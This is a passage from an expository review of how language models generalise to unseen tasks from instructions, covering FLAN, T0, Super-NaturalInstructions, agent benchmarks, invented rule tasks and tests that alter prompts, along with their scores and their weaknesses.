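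T5 passed 22% of the original questions and 15% of those that combined two questions. For paraphrases and for changes in meaning, such as replacing "waterfall" with "canyon", it had to pass both the original and the altered question. It did so for 16% of the paraphrases but only 5% of the changes in meaning, which suggests that it often relied on the general wording of a question. All the test questions were about the same three subjects as the training questions, so ZEST measures transfer only to new questions on familiar subjects.

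In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues used more varied tasks. They collected the guidelines that the creators of nine datasets had written for crowd workers and divided them into 61 tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or a plausible wrong answer. They trained BART, a small pretrained model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an output shares, in the same order, with a correct answer.

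BART scored 32 with the full instructions and 13 without any, a gain of 19 points, not 19% as the paper states. The baseline without instructions is weak, because a passage alone doesn't indicate whether to write a question about it or summarise it. Some of the gain therefore comes only from telling the model which task to do.

The paper also reports that BART beat GPT-3, which scored 24 and is more than a thousand times larger. But this ranking depended on the instructions including examples of wrong outputs. When Mishra and colleagues removed those examples, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART to 35.

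### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues at Google applied the design to a much larger pretrained model, with 137 billion parameters. They wrote about ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters. To test each cluster, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the other clusters. They called the fine-tuned model FLAN.

Before this training, the model treated instructions as text to continue. Given "'The dog runs.' Translate this sentence to French", it wrote that the dog runs after the cat. After training, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when given the best instruction wordings and when neither model had demonstrations. On seven commonsense and pronoun tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, it beat its untuned version on only three. A pretrained model can already finish sentences, so an instruction adds little on these tasks. FLAN also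 failed to return the second word of a sentence when asked, much as GPT-2 had failed the nth-word items of the Turking Test.

Webson and colleagues published a similar model, T0, a month later. They trained a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters on 39 datasets and held out four types of task at once: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the end of a sentence, and deciding which sense of a word applies. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

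One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, which closely resembles pretraining because it asks for the best ending to a description of an everyday event. T0 scored 34% with instructions and 58% when the researchers removed them and left only the text to be continued.

### Super-NaturalInstructions and InstructGPT

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these early experiments. Eighty-eight contributors supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a written definition and some examples. For the English test, the researchers held out 119 tasks and trained on 757. Their model, Tk-Instruct, is a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters. Every prompt contained a definition and two demonstrations, so the results below are not zero-shot.

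| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the output of a demonstration | – | 28.5 |
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |

T0 did barely better than the untuned T5, even though it had learned to follow instructions and had beaten GPT-3 on other tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because T0's training prompts were very different in style from their long definitions. If so, a model can learn to follow one style of instruction without learning to follow another.

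InstructGPT was OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues trained it on human annotations and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded the kind of outputs people preferred. Their main result was that human raters preferred its outputs to GPT-3's. It also scored 7 points above GPT-3 on the 119 held-out tasks, but this is weak evidence of cross-task generalisation because OpenAI did not release the training data, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it included some of those tasks. On 35 tasks in other languages, InstructGPT scored 52.8, only slightly more than the 50.3 from copying a demonstration's output.

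### More tasks matter more than more examples

All the studies that varied the number of training tasks found that more tasks helped. BART improved as Mishra and colleagues added tasks, but only when it was given instructions. FLAN kept improving up to seven task clusters, the most that Wei and colleagues tried in that experiment, although the sentiment analysis cluster contributed almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average.

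Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training tasks, up to 757, raised the score by about the same amount. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping after 64, whereas in ordinary supervised learning thousands more usually help. Examples beyond the first few dozen probably improve the model mainly at the task they come from, which won't be in the test.

Training on a wider variety of tasks can also make up for a smaller model. A T5 model with under a billion parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, nearly the same as the 48.4 scored by a T5 model with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks.

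Practice at many tasks explains only part of the effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the training instructions with task and dataset names, the average score on four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 47.0, even though the test prompts used the same kind of names.

### Does instruction tuning hurt small models?

Wei and colleagues tried instruction tuning on models of five sizes. On unseen tasks, it helped the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made the three with 8 billion or fewer worse. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly forty training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

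This can't be a general rule about size. Webson and colleagues got improvements with only 3 billion parameters, and the small T5 that scored 48.0 easily beat the untuned T5 with 11 billion. Webson and colleagues point to two differences from FLAN that could explain the conflict. Their model had learned during pretraining to fill in missing pieces of text, which may prepare a model better than predicting the next word. Their prompts were also longer and more inventive. In one, an administrator of a question-and-answer website asks whether two posts can be merged.

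The baselines also differed. FLAN's untuned version received prompts like those written for GPT-3, which resemble text to be continued and so suit a base model. T0's untuned version received the same instructions as T0. Instruction tuning looks more useful when the untuned model is also given instructions, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

### Wording and demonstrations

The studies also disagree about whether it helps to train on several wordings of each instruction. Wei and colleagues saw a very small benefit from using ten templates per dataset instead of one, and none once each cluster had four datasets. When Webson and colleagues trained on an average of 5.7 wordings per dataset instead of one, the median score rose on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. The median rose again on 9 of 11 when they added prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question to fit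 a given answer.

Because models are sensitive to wording, a comparison based on one carefully chosen prompt can make a model look much better at following instructions than it is. The published GPT-3 results use a single prompt for each dataset. Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers. It scored 58.8% with the published prompt and a median of 53%, close to guessing, with the other nine.

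What an instruction needs to contain depends on the task. Mishra and colleagues started with a one-sentence prompt and added other parts of the guidelines one at a time. Adding a definition raised the classification score from 7 to 50, probably because a few examples don't show where one class ends and another begins. Worked examples helped most with writing questions, raising the score from 27 to 53. For making small changes to a text, a list of things to avoid raised the score from 34 to 58, but worked examples lowered it from 34 to 17.

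Definitions and demonstrations also work well together. In tests by Wang and colleagues on the 3-billion-parameter T5, models scored 45.0 with definitions alone, 49.3 with two demonstrations alone and 54.3 with both. Using four demonstrations instead of two did not improve the results. Following definitions and learning from demonstrations were largely separate abilities. A model trained only on pairs of demonstrations scored 22.4 when given a definition instead, about half the score of a model trained on definitions. Models trained on both did well with either.

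Wei and colleagues found that demonstrations improved FLAN's average score on every cluster and made the model less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The largest gains were on tasks with complex outputs. On one dataset where the task was to turn database entries into sentences, for example, demonstrations raised the ROUGE-L score from 43.4 to 58.8.

### Comparison with supervised learning

The fairest comparison gives the same pretrained model a task in two ways, by instruction and by labelled examples. Mishra and colleagues trained a separate BART on labelled examples of each test task. These models averaged 66, while the BART that had only instructions for those tasks scored 32. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 1,000 examples of each of their 119 test tasks, and it scored 74.3, compared with 62.0 for Tk-Instruct. The gap is much smaller in the second study, but its model was about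 eighty times larger and each prompt included two demonstrations. On the tasks in other languages, the supervised model scored 94.0 and the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1.

Wei and colleagues compare FLAN's zero-shot scores with those of supervised models, and the gap varies widely by task. On Yelp reviews, FLAN told positive from negative with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for the supervised model. But on SNLI, the inference dataset based on photo captions, FLAN got 43.0% and the supervised model got 91.3%, while guessing would get 33.3%. FLAN beat the supervised model on a few datasets, but most of those comparisons were with BERT-large, an older and much smaller model.

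A likely reason for the difference is that an instruction conveys some tasks more completely than others. Nearly everyone agrees on what makes a review positive, but whether a statement about a photo "might be true" or "cannot be true" depends on conventions that annotators learned from their guidelines, such as how much to assume about what is outside the picture. Demonstrations can convey these conventions, and they raised FLAN's score on SNLI to 62.3%. Supervised models may also gain some of their advantage from accidental patterns in a dataset.

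Another experiment by Wei and colleagues allows a comparison within FLAN. They used prompt tuning, a form of supervised learning that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts a short string of numbers placed before each input. They trained with either 32 labelled examples or the full training set. In every case, FLAN's instruction tuning had included no tasks related to the one being tested.

| Task | Instruction, no examples | 32 labelled examples | Full training set |
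|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 80.2 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences (MultiRC) | 74.5 | 76.8 | 83.4 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 90.6 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| Inference (RTE) | 78.3 | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| Inference (CB) | 64.1 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| Filling in a missing name (ReCoRD) | 67.8 | 80.8 | 85.1 |

The instruction did about as well as 32 examples on the first three tasks and worse on the others. The full training set gave the best scores on all six. The instruction scores are averages over several wordings, which matters most for CB, where the best wording scored 83.9. CB also has only 56 test examples, so its scores are imprecise. Even so, an instruction usually helped this model no more than a few dozen labelled examples did.

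### How unfamiliar were the held-out tasks?

A held-out task may be very similar to one in the training set. Mishra and colleagues chose two test tasks at random from each of six categories. Thirteen of their 61 tasks involved writing questions, so a model tested on two of them had been trained on the other eleven. With full instructions, BART scored 46 on those two, but it scored 17 when the researchers held out all thirteen.

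The two sets of test tasks were different, but GPT-3, which was not trained on any of them, scored 33 on both. The sets were therefore probably about equally hard, and most of BART's ability to write questions from a new instruction came from training on question-writing tasks. BART outscored GPT-3 after training on similar tasks but scored lower without that training.

The same study contains an accidental test of this kind. Its random split put the only two verification tasks in the test set, which left none for training. BART scored 7 on them both with full instructions and with none. The tasks may simply have been hard, since GPT-3 scored only 11.

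The FLAN and T0 experiments held out whole types of task, which is stricter, but the boundaries between types are a matter of judgement. For example, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is a lot like deciding whether one follows from the other, so Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from FLAN's training data whenever they tested inference. T0's training data included paraphrase datasets, which may be part of why T0 beat FLAN on two of the inference datasets.

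T0's results on BIG-bench are better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tasks. BIG-bench is a collection of deliberately unusual tasks, including logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. On 13 of 14 tasks, at least one version of T0 beat all the ordinary language models that Google had tested, some of which were several times larger.

*Boosting Natural Language Generation from Instructions with Meta-Learning* (Deb, Zheng and Awadallah, 2022) measures performance separately on tasks near to and far from the training tasks. Its "weak" test has 81 randomly chosen tasks whose categories could also appear in training. Its "strong" test has 33 tasks in summarising and writing titles, two categories excluded from training.

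Deb and colleagues tested methods that push a model to use its instructions. In one, a second network reads the instruction and adjusts the main model's weights, so the main model can't easily ignore the instruction. Such methods helped most on the strong test and on tasks that were hard for the ordinary model. The result on hard tasks needs some caution, because hard tasks were defined as those on which the ordinary model scored badly. Some of those low scores will have been due to bad luck, and any other method would tend to improve on them.

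### What pretraining already contained

A task held out of instruction tuning may still appear in the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining text for their test examples, counting a match when a run of about 13 words appeared in both. In some datasets, nearly every example had a match, including 98.6% of those in one inference dataset and 99.4% of those in DROP, a set of questions about passages.

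Most of the matches were harmless. In DROP, 99.6% of the matches the researchers inspected were in the passages alone, and none included both a question and its answer. Scores on the examples without a match were no lower overall. They were more than 1% lower on only two of the datasets where overlap could plausibly have helped, and in both the task is to continue a text.

This check finds copies of test examples, but it can't show that the task is new to the model. Webson and colleagues note that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is exactly the data used to train a supervised question-answering system. They suspect that such material explains much of the zero-shot ability of pretrained models. A model could have been trained on thousands of these lists even if none of them contained a question from the test.

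Translation counted as an unseen task for FLAN, but about 10% of the pretraining text was not in English. On BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, the untuned model scored 11.2 on English to French without demonstrations and 31.5 with five. FLAN scored 32.9 from instructions alone. The untuned model could therefore already translate almost as well when given demonstrations, and instruction tuning let it do so without them.

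Some models' pretraining even includes supervised tasks. Deb and colleagues warn that this is true of publicly available versions of T5, so they used BART instead. The warning may not apply to every version, since Webson and colleagues describe the version they used as pretrained only on web text.

### The old benchmarks today

Good results on these benchmarks no longer show on their own that a current model generalises to unseen tasks. The test tasks were published along with the training tasks, and researchers soon began to train on both. Webson and colleagues produced a version of T0 called T0++, whose training data included most of the datasets they had held out from T0, but not those for inference. Deb and colleagues split Super-NaturalInstructions into training and test tasks in their own way, so a task held out in one study could be a training task in another.

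A high score from a recent commercial model therefore has the same weakness as InstructGPT's score in 2022, because outsiders don't know what the model was trained on. The benchmarks remain useful for controlled experiments, in which researchers choose the fine-tuning tasks and compare models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Even then, pretraining text collected after 2022 may contain the test tasks.

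### Agents in new combinations of services

Recent work applies the design to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates the tasks automatically. Each environment is a simulated service, such as hotel booking, with its own database and tools. A task may require an agent to book a flight and a hotel and then reserve a restaurant that suits both the arrival time and the hotel's location, and a program checks the result.

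The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 800 worked solutions to tasks in a single environment, then used reinforcement learning on 2,154 tasks that involved two or more environments. The reward came from the automatic checks, so this second stage needed no correct outputs to imitate.

One test combined environments that had each appeared in training, but never together. The table shows how much training raised the percentage of tasks the models completed.

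| Model size | Gain on familiar combinations | Gain on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 6.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 4 billion | 30.0 points | 24.0 points |
| 8 billion | 28.0 points | 16.0 points |

Most of the benefit carried over, but for the largest model only slightly more than half did. The two groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap could be due to a difference in difficulty. Like Leonandya and colleagues' coloured-block experiment, this is evidence about new arrangements of known parts.

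In a second test, the tasks were longer than any in training. Training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, while those in the two test sets needed 16 to 18 and 24 to 28. The two larger models improved on both sets during training, but the smallest got worse on the longest tasks in the later stages. The score was the average share of checks passed, and an agent can pass most checks without finishing the task. Yu and colleagues say their results do not establish that agents can reliably complete much longer tasks or tasks in entirely new services.

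They also used four agent benchmarks built by other researchers to measure how close each test instruction was in meaning to the training instructions, and divided the tasks into four groups by similarity. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved on average even in the least similar group, and gains did not consistently increase with similarity. This is encouraging, and few of the earlier studies measured similarity at all. But two instructions can be about different subjects and still require the same sequence of actions, so the measure may make some tasks look newer than they are.

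Variety in training helped here too. Yu and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and compared reinforcement learning on single-environment tasks with reinforcement learning on tasks that crossed environments. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of general assistant work, the model trained on single-environment tasks scored 15.4%, and the model trained on cross-environment tasks scored 20.0%. The cross-environment model was also much better at using one tool's output in a later step.

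After the full training programme, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 14.4% to 23.6% on Claw-Eval and from 1.7% to 10.8% on a shopping benchmark that requires long plans. On τ²-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer, it improved only from 11.5% to 12.3%. Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model without this training, scored 77.9% on Claw-Eval and 70.0% on the shopping benchmark, but nobody outside the company that built it knows how many similar tasks it was trained on.

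## Invented tasks that control what the model has seen

Researchers invent their own tasks when they need to know exactly what a model has seen. They define a small language of instructions, write a program that computes the correct output for any instruction and input, and train a network on some of the instructions while keeping the rest for testing. If the network starts from random weights, it has learned only from these training examples.

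An invented language also lets researchers choose how the test instructions differ from the training instructions. They can rearrange familiar symbols, make the instructions longer, or add a symbol that never appeared in training. In ordinary English, such differences tend to occur together. A held-out crowdwork task may have longer guidelines than the training tasks, concern a different subject, and require a new skill.

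### Regular expressions as instructions

Programmers search text with short patterns called regular expressions. *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) treats each expression as the instruction for a separate task, deciding whether a given string matches the pattern. The strings contain only the letters a and b. An expression can place one pattern after another, offer a choice between two, or use a star to repeat one zero or more times.

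Suppose a model has learned $a^*b$ and $(ab)^*$ from examples. The expression $a^*b$ accepts any number of a's followed by one b, such as "b" or "aaab", and $(ab)^*$ accepts repetitions of "ab", such as "abab". A new instruction, $(a^*b)^*$, combines them by repeating the whole pattern $a^*b$. The string "aabab" matches because it divides into "aab" and "ab", which both match $a^*b$. The string "aba" does not match because its final a has no b after it. Every symbol in the new expression is familiar, but both learned expressions reject "aabab", so to answer correctly the model has to apply the star to a group that already contains a star.

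Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5-Large, a pretrained model with 1.2 billion parameters that processes text one character at a time, so letters were not merged into larger tokens. They trained it on 1,000 regular expressions with 20 strings each and tested it on 500 others, with an average of about 200 strings each. No test expression accepted exactly the same strings as a training expression, so none was just a training expression written differently. Pretraining had probably taught such models little about the task, since GPT-3 did no better than chance when prompted without fine-tuning.

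The fine-tuned model was right on 97.1% of strings, averaged over expressions. It reached 90% accuracy on 89.6% of the expressions and got every string right on 69.9%. The correct answers contain no noise, so a model that had fully learned what the symbols mean would have scored 100% on all three measures.

The model did worse on expressions that require a certain kind of counting. For example, $(aa)^*$ accepts only even numbers of a's, so checking a string against it means keeping track of whether the number of a's so far is odd or even. The model reached 90% accuracy on 71.9% of the expressions that require this kind of counting and on 91.9% of the others. It also did worse on longer expressions, reaching 90% accuracy on 80.3% of those with six operations, the maximum, and on well over 90% of shorter ones. A third of the test expressions contained a part that no training expression contained.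 The model did worse on these, but only because they tended to be longer, and the difference disappeared among expressions with the same number of operations.

The largest difference was between expressions that accept few strings and expressions that accept many. The model reached 90% accuracy on 95.1% of those that accept at most 64 short strings, but on only 57.5% of those that accept more. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a pattern with few matches is easier to approximate with a crude shortcut. They also suggest that models may struggle with imprecise instructions in general, but this explanation is less likely because a regular expression is never imprecise. For example, $(a^*b)^*$ accepts about half of all strings, but its meaning is exact: the string must be empty or end in b.

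They then built a harder set of expressions that all require cyclic counting and accept more than 64 strings. The strings in this set also require the model to keep track of more of what came before.

| Training expressions | Test expressions | Share learned to 90% accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 89.6% | 97.1% |
| Hard | Hard | 65.6% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary | Hard | 23.4% | 77.2% |
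| Hard | Ordinary | 11.0% | 66.8% |

The bottom row shows that training on hard expressions did not prepare the model for ordinary ones, where guessing would get 50%, even though both sets use the same few symbols. The model had learned to handle expressions similar to those in its training set, but had not learned what the symbols mean well enough to apply them to other expressions.

### How many instructions a network needs

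Finlayson and colleagues used 20 strings per expression because this produced the best model of the ways they tried to divide 20,000 examples. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, studied this trade-off with a simpler task, replacing one string of letters with another. Each rule changes only the first match, so "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small transformers from random weights on a million examples, varied the number of different rules these examples covered, and tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

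Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while those trained on more than 1,000 succeeded even with few examples of each. This is probably because a network can store a few hundred rules separately, but with thousands it is easier to learn the general operation of finding one string and inserting another.

The thresholds vary. An earlier version of the study, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), also changed how often the string to be replaced occurred in each input. The table shows accuracy on unseen rules when the test inputs contained 1 to 20 occurrences.

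| Occurrences in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| Always 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

More varied inputs therefore lowered the number of rules that the networks needed, though they could not make up for having only 200.

Generalisation depended on the kind of training rules as well as their number. Networks could not apply less restricted rules when they were trained only on rules made of repeated letters, such as "aaabbb → bbbccc", only on rules with repeating blocks, or only on rules with mirrored strings. Combining repeated letters with repeating blocks did not help. Networks trained on all three kinds applied unrestricted rules with high accuracy after 5,000 training rules, but could not apply them after 500.

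In another test, some rules did not apply to the given input, and the correct response was then to return the input unchanged. Networks trained on too few rules copied every input. An average over all cases would have given them credit for following instructions, so Zhang and colleagues scored the cases where the rule applied separately from those where it did not. Networks trained on more than about 400 rules handled both kinds of case.

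One objection is that these networks learned only one task. "Find this string and insert that one" is a single operation, and the two strings could count as part of its input. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar point about SCAN, an earlier dataset of commands such as "jump twice". A researcher can treat each command as a separate instruction, or all of them as inputs to one translation task. The rewriting experiments are good evidence about how a network learns to apply a general operation to new strings, but weaker evidence about moving from, say, translation to summarising.

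Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, on 50,000 examples of applying an algebraic rule, such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, to a longer expression. To use this rule on $(2x+5)^2 - (3y-6)^2$, the model has to recognise that $a$ stands for $2x+5$ and $b$ for $3y-6$. Accuracy on unseen rules rose with the number of training rules, even though each rule then had fewer examples.

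Variety also helped on a practical task. DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model for writing programs, averaged 64.2% on four coding tests after fine-tuning on 20,000 coding examples. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1%, above the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5%, so the smaller share of general instructions helped more than the larger one.

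Wang and colleagues saw steady gains from adding natural-language tasks, with no sharp threshold. Their models had already learned English, and the scores were averages over many different tasks, which would hide a jump on any one of them.

### Sentences that direct a simple network

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, combined English instructions with 50 tasks from psychology laboratories, which the network could learn only in the experiment. In a typical task, two stimuli appear at different angles and the network must respond in the direction of the stronger stimulus. In others, it must respond in the direction of the weaker stimulus, respond only if two stimuli match, or attend to just one of two sensory channels.

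A pretrained language model turns the instruction into a list of 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which processes its inputs step by step, receives these numbers along with the stimuli and produces the response. The researchers usually left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only the recurrent network and the connection between the two. They trained on 45 tasks at a time and measured performance on the first attempt at the other five.

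| How the network learned which task to do | Correct on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| Instruction through GPT-2, smaller version | 57% |
| Counts of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| Instruction through GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% |
| Instruction through SBERT | 79% |
| Instruction through SBERT, larger version | 83% |
| A hand-made code for the features of each task | 88% |

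The arbitrary codes contain no information about a new task, so a network given them can reach 39% only through habits that suit most of the tasks, such as waiting for the signal to respond. Word counts alone, without word order, provided more than half of the improvement from 39% to 83%. They can help this much because a single word, such as "weaker", can determine what to do in these tasks.

SBERT did better than GPT-2 with far fewer parameters. Its developers had trained it to represent the meaning of whole sentences, partly on SNLI, whereas GPT-2 had learned only to predict the next word. The result is evidence about how easily a simple network can use each model's representations. It doesn't show that next-word prediction is a poor basis for following instructions, since the experiment did not let GPT-2 produce any text.

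Two checks support the claim that the networks used the instructions. When the researchers gave the networks the instruction for a different unseen task, the best models lost the most accuracy. When they held out four to six tasks from the same family, both SBERT versions still scored 71% or 72%, about the same as the network with hand-made codes. Instructions containing "if" were harder for every model, but the network with hand-made codes lost less accuracy on them, so part of the difficulty came from the more complex sentences.

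Riveland and Pouget attribute the generalisation to a structure that instructions and tasks share. Take the unseen task "respond to the weaker stimulus in channel 1". The network has practised choosing the weaker stimulus in channel 2 and the stronger one in both channels. If the change from "stronger" to "weaker" shifts the network's activity in the same direction whichever channel is involved, the activity needed for the new task is roughly

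$$\text{weaker}_1 \approx \text{stronger}_1 + (\text{weaker}_2 - \text{stronger}_2).$$

The larger SBERT version had this structure in both its instruction representations and the recurrent network's activity, and it got 82% on this task. The larger GPT-2 did not separate "stronger" from "weaker" in this way and got 6%. Across models and unseen tasks, a measure of this structure had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy. Wrong instructions also sharply reduced the measure. The structure is therefore a plausible explanation, though the correlation leaves much of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

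The researchers also ran the process in reverse. They gave a network a task without an instruction, let it find suitable values for the 64 numbers from feedback on its responses, and had another network put the resulting activity into words. Partner networks that had never practised the tasks got 78% correct from these sentences, but only 28% when they received the 64 numbers directly, because numbers that suit one network's weights do not suit another's.

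### Composed tasks and misleading symbols

A new task may also consist of several familiar steps in sequence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, trained small transformers on three operations: $x+1$, $2x$ and $x-3$. All arithmetic was modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. In sequence, the three operations give a task that was not in the training data:

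$$2(x+1) - 3 = 2x - 1.$$

For example, starting from 12, the steps give 13, 26, 9 and then 6. The researchers compared three ways of getting the answer, with up to 64 demonstrations in the prompt.

| Method | Error with 1 demonstration | Error with 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer directly | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Follow the plan $x+1$, $2x$, $x-3$ | 45.6% | 0.8% |
| Follow the plan $x+2$, $2x-2$, $x-3$ | 87.7% | 89.8% |

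Guessing would be wrong about 94% of the time. The plan in the bottom row is just as long and also leads to $2x-1$, but its first two operations were not in the training data. Writing out intermediate steps was therefore not enough, because the networks needed steps they could already perform. The researchers supplied the plans, so the experiment does not show whether a model could have found a good one.

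Tong and colleagues also studied familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. They call an instruction unsupported if pretraining never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", while in text about programming "revert" usually means "undo". Suppose such an instruction favours the wrong task by an amount $C$, and each demonstration adds evidence $\alpha$ for the right one. After $N$ demonstrations, the error is at most about

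$$\beta e^{-\alpha N + C},$$

where $\beta$ does not depend on $N$. If one misleading instruction governs the whole prompt, $C$ is fixed and enough demonstrations will outweigh it. If every demonstration has a different misleading instruction, $C$ can grow as fast as the evidence. The proof has to assume a finite value for $C$, because the training data do not determine how a model will treat a pairing that never occurred.

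The researchers looked for this pattern in Qwen3-235B by giving it up to 50 addition problems written with the wrong symbol. When every problem used "×", the model's confidence in the correct sum recovered with more examples. When the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−", its confidence stayed low and unstable. This is weak evidence because all the prompts ended in the same question, and nobody can verify that Qwen's training data never used "×" for addition.

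### Languages described in English

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules of fictional languages in English, with no examples of correct output. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. To test this view, the researchers wrote rules whose correct outputs look very unlike ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without reasoning, all now old models.

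One set of prompts tested whether models used strange letter pairs only because the pairs were in the prompt. GPT-4o used almost none of them when the prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. When the prompt described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the listed pairs made up 57% of the letter pairs in the median output. The base model, Llama, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

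In other prompts, the researchers asked for an extra, irrelevant verb beside each verb. When they also asked for the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model, but the models also marked fewer of the extra verbs correctly.

The hardest task was translating text into digits and punctuation using about 17 rules. For example, "Her mother's cat" becomes 354075608, where 3 stands for a pronoun, 5 for female, 4 for possessive, 0 for a space, 756 for "mother's" and 8 for "cat". On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes produced exact translations, which are hard to explain as repetition of familiar text.

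The researchers searched eight collections of training text for 19 phrases from their rules and answers, and found no relevant matches. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the type of task was probably familiar, because ciphers and translation puzzles are common online. The results suggest that some models can combine many familiar operations in a new way from a description alone.

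### New combinations, longer instructions and new primitives

The evidence is strongest for new combinations of known parts. Networks can learn to handle them, but only if they train on enough different instructions and the training covers the right kinds. The regular-expression model failed on new combinations of the same symbols when the combinations came from a different part of the language.

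The evidence on longer or deeper instructions is more limited. Finlayson and colleagues showed that length makes a task harder, but they tested no expressions with more operations than the longest training expressions. Tong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on six-digit addition and tested it on seven digits. A plan made of trained steps improved the model's accuracy, while a plan that required untrained additions made it less accurate than it was without a plan. Even with good steps, errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, the whole task can fail almost 10% of the time.

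A primitive is a basic symbol or operation that the instruction language does not build from others. A network cannot interpret a wholly new primitive unless something connects it to what the network has already learned. A definition can make this connection, as when Zimmerman and colleagues stated that 8 means "cat". Demonstrations can too, as when Leonandya and colleagues' network inferred that "roze" meant "red". In both cases, the primitive was a new name for a familiar concept. The operation $x+2$ was itself new to the networks trained on only three operations, and they did not learn it even from 64 demonstrations. A network trained on many different additions would probably treat $x+2$ as just another combination, so what counts as a primitive depends on the training as well as on the language.

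These experiments can't show how many tasks a large language model needs, because a pretrained model starts with knowledge that the small networks lacked. The older models' failures also don't set a limit for current models, which can work through a pattern one character at a time before answering. Invented instructions have exact meanings, while people leave things out and expect the reader to infer them. Fictional rule books written by experts are closer to real guidance but allow less control. In most of these tasks, a network could not infer what to do from the input alone, as a pretrained model sometimes can with ordinary text.

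## Tests that change or remove the instruction

A model can succeed on an unseen task without using the instruction if the input, the allowed labels, the demonstrations or other clues reveal the task. Good results on held-out tasks therefore may not show that the model used the instruction. Researchers test this by removing, damaging or reversing the instruction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

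If removing the instruction doesn't lower a model's score, the other clues were enough for that task, but the model might still use an instruction when it has to. A test in which the instruction calls for a different answer from the usual one is more informative, because the model's output shows which task it performed.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?" Misleading templates asked for something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put a remark about cooking bonito flakes between the premise and the hypothesis, and empty templates contained only the premise and the hypothesis.

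The researchers fine-tuned models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples written in one of these templates and compared how fast the models learned. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to versions of T5 and T0 with 11 billion. The much larger GPT-3 got 16 examples in its prompt instead. Models learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with correct instructions. Misleading templates slowed some models, but in no consistent pattern. Most models did much worse with empty templates, so they were not skipping the extra text.

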